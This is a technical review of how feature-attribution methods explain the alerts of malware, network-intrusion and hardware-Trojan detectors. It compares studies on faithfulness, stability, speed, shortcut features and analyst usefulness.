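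A team that is still building its detector could also use a network that produces an explanation along with each prediction. Shreekumar and colleagues designed one that compares selected features with typical patterns for each class. It was slightly less accurate on some tasks, such as phishing websites, where it reached 93.9% instead of 96.5%.

The published rankings vary too much with the data and software to replace a trial on the detector itself. A good sample for the trial includes past alerts, missed attacks and the largest files the detector has to handle, because the query-based methods fail mostly on files classified as benign and LEMNA becomes slow on large files. For each file, the analyst can replace the top ten features with values from several harmless files and compare the change in the logit with the change from replacing ten random features.

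## What attributions have shown in malware and intrusion detection

Attributions can help an analyst check an alert, an engineer find out what a detector has learned, and an operator decide how to respond. They may also affect whether an organization uses a detector at all. Kumar and Thing (2024) evaluated the explainability of current deep-learning intrusion detectors and report that practitioners hesitate to deploy them because they can't see how or why the models reach their decisions. Two of the studies below explain decision trees, not neural networks, so their SHAP results apply only loosely to DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

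### Checking an alert on a 5G network

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared SHAP with logic-based explanations, which list feature values that together guarantee the alert. Their detector was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They trained it separately on three datasets:

- 5G-NIDD has about 1.2 million traffic flows with 92 features and covers floods and port scans.
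- MSA has 25,160 samples with 478 features and covers attacks on the signals that phones exchange with the network.
- PFCP has 7,199 flows with 83 features and covers attacks on the protocol that manages data sessions.

They explained 268 correct alerts. They used TreeExplainer, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, and did not report a set of reference inputs. Without such a set, TreeExplainer uses the training examples that followed each branch to estimate the effect of leaving out a feature. For the logic-based explanations, they used VoTE-XAI, a tool for sets of decision trees.

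| Dataset | Features with a positive SHAP score | Features in one logic-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The SHAP lists are longer partly because the researchers counted every positive score, however small. An analyst could read only the top ten, but could then no longer be sure that the list was complete.

The logic-based explanations also varied less between alerts of the same attack type, and nearly all of them contained the same features. SHAP scores varied widely. In SYN floods, which overwhelm a server with connection requests, the score for mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28. However, the researchers judged SHAP by the size of its scores and VoTE-XAI by which features appeared in its explanations. Mean packet size always had a positive SHAP score, so it would be perfectly stable by the second measure.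 Other SHAP scores fell to zero for some alerts, so the difference in measures doesn't explain the whole gap.

SHAP gave almost no weight to some features that VoTE-XAI's logic-based explanations needed. For SYN scans, a type of port scan, total bytes appeared in 92% of the logic-based explanations but had an average SHAP score of about zero. The timing of the connection handshake, a recognized sign of scans and floods, appeared in at least 85% of the logic-based explanations for three attack types, but its SHAP scores were also close to zero. VoTE-XAI, however, missed none of SHAP's top features.

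A feature can be necessary for the guarantee but of little use to an analyst. For example, 96% of the explanations for HTTP floods included a condition on ping requests. HTTP traffic is never a ping, so this condition probably only rules out an impossible case.

Computing one logic-based explanation took about 0.002 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for SHAP. Finding every minimal explanation of an alert took up to 9 seconds on 5G-NIDD. On MSA it took about 17 hours for one attack type, so the researchers stopped each search after an hour. Their stability results for MSA cover only the explanations found by then.

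Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also examined all 37 false alarms on 5G-NIDD. Both methods attributed them mainly to the size and shape of the traffic and to basic header fields. The explanations of real UDP floods also included features of the network path or the handshake. They suggest that an expert could use this difference to give likely false alarms a lower priority. They didn't test the idea on new alerts, and 37 cases are too few to show how many real attacks would also get a lower priority.

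### Impossible traffic

Attribution methods can also depend on how a detector responds to impossible traffic. A network flow's longest packet can't be shorter than its average packet, for example, and only TCP flows can have TCP flags. LIME and SHAP may break these rules when they alter features, and integrated gradients may break them at the points it evaluates between the reference and the input.

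*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT that take such rules into account. It used four public intrusion datasets and three kinds of detector, but applied DeepLIFT and integrated gradients only to the neural network.

The new version of LIME repairs its altered flows before running the detector on them. SHAP uses harmless training flows as references and, in its model-independent form, repairs the mixtures too. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the researchers replaced a reference of zeros with the training flow b whose logit s is closest to the alert threshold τ:

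b = the training flow z with the smallest |s(z) − τ|

With a threshold of 0, a reference logit of 0.1 and an alert logit of 3, the scores add up to 2.9. They explain why the flow crossed the threshold, but not how it differs from normal traffic.

For integrated gradients, the researchers also stopped interpolating between categories, since no flow is half TCP and half UDP. Their version moves the numerical features along a straight line and then switches each category in one step. If changing the numerical features raises the logit from 0.1 to 1.5 and switching the protocol then raises it to 3, the protocol's attribution is 1.5. The first stage can still produce invalid traffic, such as a UDP flow with TCP flags when the reference is UDP and the alert is TCP.

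El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that a method confined to valid traffic gives the same explanation for any two detectors that respond identically to that traffic. For integrated gradients, the detectors' gradients must match as well as their outputs. For example, the functions f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v have the same output whenever v is 0, but their slopes with respect to v are 0 and 1. Two detectors could therefore have the same outputs on all valid traffic and still receive different attributions.

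To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked features with their means and correlated the scores with the change in the output. The averages for the neural network were:

| Method | Standard version | Protocol-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

DeepLIFT overtook integrated gradients, but the test can't show which version is more faithful. Replacing features with their means can itself produce impossible traffic, and a flow near the threshold is a different reference from the mean.

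Standard LIME chose the same top features on repeated runs in 6 of 12 comparisons. In those six, the protocol-aware version had an average overlap of only 0.575. The researchers changed both the sampling and the repair step, so they can't tell which caused the drop. They also didn't measure how often the standard methods broke protocol rules.

With the same threshold reference, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients ranked features very similarly, with correlations above 0.91 on three of the datasets. DeepLIFT took 6.7 milliseconds per explanation, integrated gradients took 54.6, and the protocol-aware version of LIME took about 1,700. DeepLIFT is therefore the practical choice for an analyst who has a neural network detector and needs explanations at the same time as the alerts.

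The researchers also made small changes to the traffic to mislead the detector, repaired the altered flows and recomputed the attribution scores. The scores from protocol-aware DeepLIFT and integrated gradients changed least among the eight versions tested, but their average similarity to the original scores was only 0.45 and 0.41, respectively, where 1 means the scores kept the same proportions.

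### Checking a suspicious logic gate

Engineers who look for hardware Trojans also have to check many false alarms. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture, and no software update can remove it. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) trained XGBoost to flag individual logic gates in 30 circuits from the public Trust-Hub benchmark. The detector used five features of each gate, such as its distance from the chip's outputs. On 11,392 test gates, it found 50 of the 72 Trojan gates and raised 54 false alarms.

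Gradient attribution took 0.16 milliseconds per gate, SHAP took 1.10 and LIME took 24.4. The SHAP scores were relative to the model's average prediction on the training data, and gradient attribution used no reference.

These times are weak evidence about neural networks. The output of a set of decision trees is flat except where a feature crosses a threshold, so it has no useful gradient. The researchers approximated one by raising each feature by 0.01 and dividing the change in the output by 0.01. All five features are whole numbers, so a step of 0.01 should rarely cross a threshold, and the estimated gradient should usually be zero.

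Whitten and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that the gradient gives the same feature weights as SHAP and LIME. The gradient's top feature was the number of inputs to nearby upstream gates, while the top feature for both SHAP and LIME was the distance to a chip output. SHAP and LIME didn't agree closely with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.30 per gate.

The researchers also explained each prediction by showing the five most similar gates from the training data. The weighted vote of these gates supported the prediction by 96.5% on average, but by only 75.3% for Trojan gates. The overall average is high mainly because more than 99% of the gates are harmless. An engineer can at least look up the similar gates in their original circuits, which a list of scores doesn't allow.

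The detector's F1 score fell from 0.568 to 0.033 when it was tested on a family of circuits left out of its training data. Yet SHAP had ranked the five features in the same order for circuits made with two different manufacturing processes. A consistent ranking is therefore no evidence that a detector will work on new designs.

### What a malware detector learned from raw bytes

Attributions can also reveal what a detector has learned without human guidance. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019), an early study from the security company FireEye, examined a convolutional network that reads the first 100 kilobytes of a Windows program. Its designers do not specify where the header ends or which bytes are instructions. The network converts each byte into ten learned numbers, called an embedding, and passes these through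 five convolutional layers.

The researchers trained three versions of the network. The first used 7.27 million files, half of them malware, and the second used 15.62 million, a fifth of them malware. The third used the larger set with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. The first version did best on later files, with an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.919 for the second and 0.869 for the third.

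The researchers explained whole predictions with GradientSHAP, which, like expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over random references. The references came from 4,000 files, half malware and half harmless, and each explanation used 1,000 random samples. Byte values are categories, not quantities, so the researchers applied the method to the embeddings and summed the ten scores for each byte. They then merged neighboring bytes whose scores had the same sign.

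They explained six files from the ransomware families WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit. Several regions had high scores:

- The checksum, a number that should match the file's contents, was zero. This counted toward malware in the two versions without dropout.
- The security directory, which points to a signed program's certificate, was missing.
- The file contained the import and export tables of a second program hidden inside it. These tables list the functions that a program uses and offers.
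- The names of several imported functions also scored highly.
- The Rich header, which Microsoft's linker adds when it builds a program, counted toward a harmless verdict.

The attribution to the Rich header was surprising because the header's contents are scrambled. Coull and Gardner think the network detects the header's presence from the position of the text that follows it. The header's presence would be informative because Microsoft's tools add it, and much malware is built with other companies' tools. They didn't test this explanation, for example by moving the text and running the network again.

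Most of these regions correspond to features that experts already use in hand-built detectors. This makes the results plausible, but the researchers ran no deletion test to confirm that the network depended on those regions. Half of the references were malware, so the scores show how a ransomware file differed from a mixed set, not from harmless programs. The method compares bytes at the same position in each file. This makes sense for headers, which have a fairly regular layout, but further into a file, bytes at the same position can serve unrelated purposes.

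The study also shows why looking at individual neurons isn't enough. Filters in the first layer responded to common instruction sequences, but these didn't stand out in the explanations of whole predictions.

### Shortcuts in recorded traffic

A high score can also reveal that a detector has learned something about the experiment rather than about attacks. In the 5G comparison, SHAP and VoTE-XAI ranked a flow's sequence number among the most important features for every attack type in 5G-NIDD. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani treat it as a relevant sign of malicious activity, but if the number reflects the order in which the laboratory recorded the flows, the detector may have learned when the researchers ran each attack. On PFCP, SHAP gave high scores to the source and destination addresses, which could identify the attacking machines. Two methods that agree on such a feature may both describe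 the detector correctly, even though the detector would fail on another network.

Shreekumar and colleagues, whose self-explaining detector appeared in the previous section, give a similar example. Every packet carries a time-to-live value, which limits how many devices can forward it. In their intrusion dataset, most harmless flows had a minimum value of 31, while malicious flows often had higher values, such as 254. They acknowledge that this pattern is specific to the dataset, but still consider it a strength that their method ranked the value among the top three features in two examples, while SHAP ranked it eighth and tenth. However, they applied SHAP to a different network, which may have relied on the value less.

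The value also explained two of the detector's mistakes. The detector missed a malicious flow with a value of 31 and flagged a harmless one with a value of 254. These explanations would give an engineer good reason to remove the feature and retrain the detector.

Feature rankings can also help simplify a detector. El-Mahmoud and colleagues ranked features by their average absolute scores and trained new classifiers on the highest-ranked ones. With protocol-aware integrated gradients, they removed 90.5% of the inputs and lost 0.89 percentage points of F1 in the median case. Like other tests that retrain the model, this one doesn't show how the original detector used those features.

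### Turning an explanation into a defence rule

*xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that explains a detector's alerts and turns the explanations into defence rules. The conference slides give the example of a flow with a score of 0.2 and the label "malicious". From that alert alone, an operator can't tell whether to block the flow or the whole machine, and a wrong decision can do harm.

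Wei and colleagues identify two difficulties in explaining network alerts. A detector may judge traffic partly by earlier traffic, so the current input may not fully explain an alert. Features of network traffic also depend on one another in complex ways, so a method that treats them as independent can produce misleading explanations.

Attribution scores alone are not enough to choose a defence rule. Suppose an alert has high scores for a port number and for a high packet rate. Blocking the port would stop legitimate traffic, but a rule that requires both conditions would miss slower attacks. Analysts therefore have to test each rule on recorded traffic, both harmless and malicious, before using it.

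Wei and colleagues report that their system generates practical rules efficiently and helps find the causes of detection errors. But the system was the slowest method in tests by Shreekumar and colleagues, taking about two hours to explain a set of test flows that integrated gradients explained in 28 seconds. It also relies on random sampling, so its top features could change between runs, which would be a problem for rules that block traffic automatically.

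In separate work, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani gave logic-based explanations to a small language model, Open-Mistral-7B, and asked it to suggest countermeasures. They checked the suggestions against an expert catalogue of threats to 5G networks. They describe the results as encouraging but preliminary, and say that the model can't replace expert judgment.

### Detectors that explain themselves

Some researchers would rather build the explanation into the detector. The design by Shreekumar and colleagues, called XSEC, learns ten prototypes for each class, which are typical patterns of that class. Each prototype has a mask, a list of ones and zeros that selects some of the features. XSEC converts the selected features into an embedding and measures its squared distance d² from the prototype. The similarity is

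s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. The last layer sees only these similarities, so they fully determine the prediction. To explain a prediction, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity. For example, if two prototypes have similarities of 3 and 2, a feature in both masks scores 5, and a feature in only one mask scores 3 or 2.

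The argument for this design is that the explanation uses the same quantities as the prediction. A separate method has to reconstruct how the detector reached its prediction, and LIME and SHAP do this with random samples. XSEC gives the same explanation every time and needs only one forward pass.

However, XSEC passes the selected features to an ordinary neural network and doesn't show how that network combines them. Its scores are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the verdict. The masks are also the same for every input. Because the researchers scaled each feature to have a mean of zero, a mask replaces every excluded feature with its average value, which serves as a hidden reference.

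The design also makes the detector less accurate. On PDF malware, XSEC was 98.95% accurate, compared with 99.85% for an ordinary network, so XSEC made seven times as many errors. On phishing websites, XSEC flagged 7.1% of legitimate sites as phishing, while a convolutional network flagged 3.1%.

For a detector already in use, integrated gradients avoids this loss because it leaves the network unchanged. It was just as stable as XSEC in every test. It took 27.6 seconds for the intrusion test set, compared with 4.6 for XSEC, but that is still fast enough for most alerts. It also gives signed scores and lets the analyst choose the reference. XSEC makes more sense for a new detector if the team can accept more errors in return for an explanation with every prediction.

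Shreekumar and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter its explanation without altering the prediction. XSEC's explanations kept an average similarity of 0.754 to the originals, compared with 0.131 for LIME. The researchers didn't run this test on integrated gradients, so it doesn't show that XSEC withstands such changes better than integrated gradients does.

### Whether scores help analysts

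None of these studies measured whether analysts make better decisions with attribution scores. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani leave user studies to future work, and Whitten and colleagues list the lack of a study with practising engineers as a limitation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues say their tests can screen methods before investigators use them, but only research with people can establish effects on trust, decisions or workflow. They cite earlier studies of practitioners, which found that explanations are useful in security work only if they help with verification and investigation.

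The closest evidence on how attribution scores affect experts' judgment of alerts comes from interviews by Bhusal and colleagues, in which experts gave explanations low ratings. The researchers believed theirs was the first study to assess usability in security this way. The low ratings are a reason for doubt, but they are opinions, and the study didn't test whether the experts would have judged alerts more accurately without the scores.

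One response is to express explanations in terms analysts already use. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework that aims to match analysts' knowledge of the field. Familiar terms should make an explanation quicker to read, but they could also make a false alarm more convincing if the explanation describes a typical attack rather than what the detector responded to.

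A direct test would give all analysts the same mixture of real attacks and false alarms, show attribution scores to a randomly chosen half of the analysts, and compare the two groups' verdicts and the time they took. It would also need some alerts that the detector raised for a bad reason, such as a time-to-live value, to show whether the scores help analysts notice the mistake or make them more likely to accept it.
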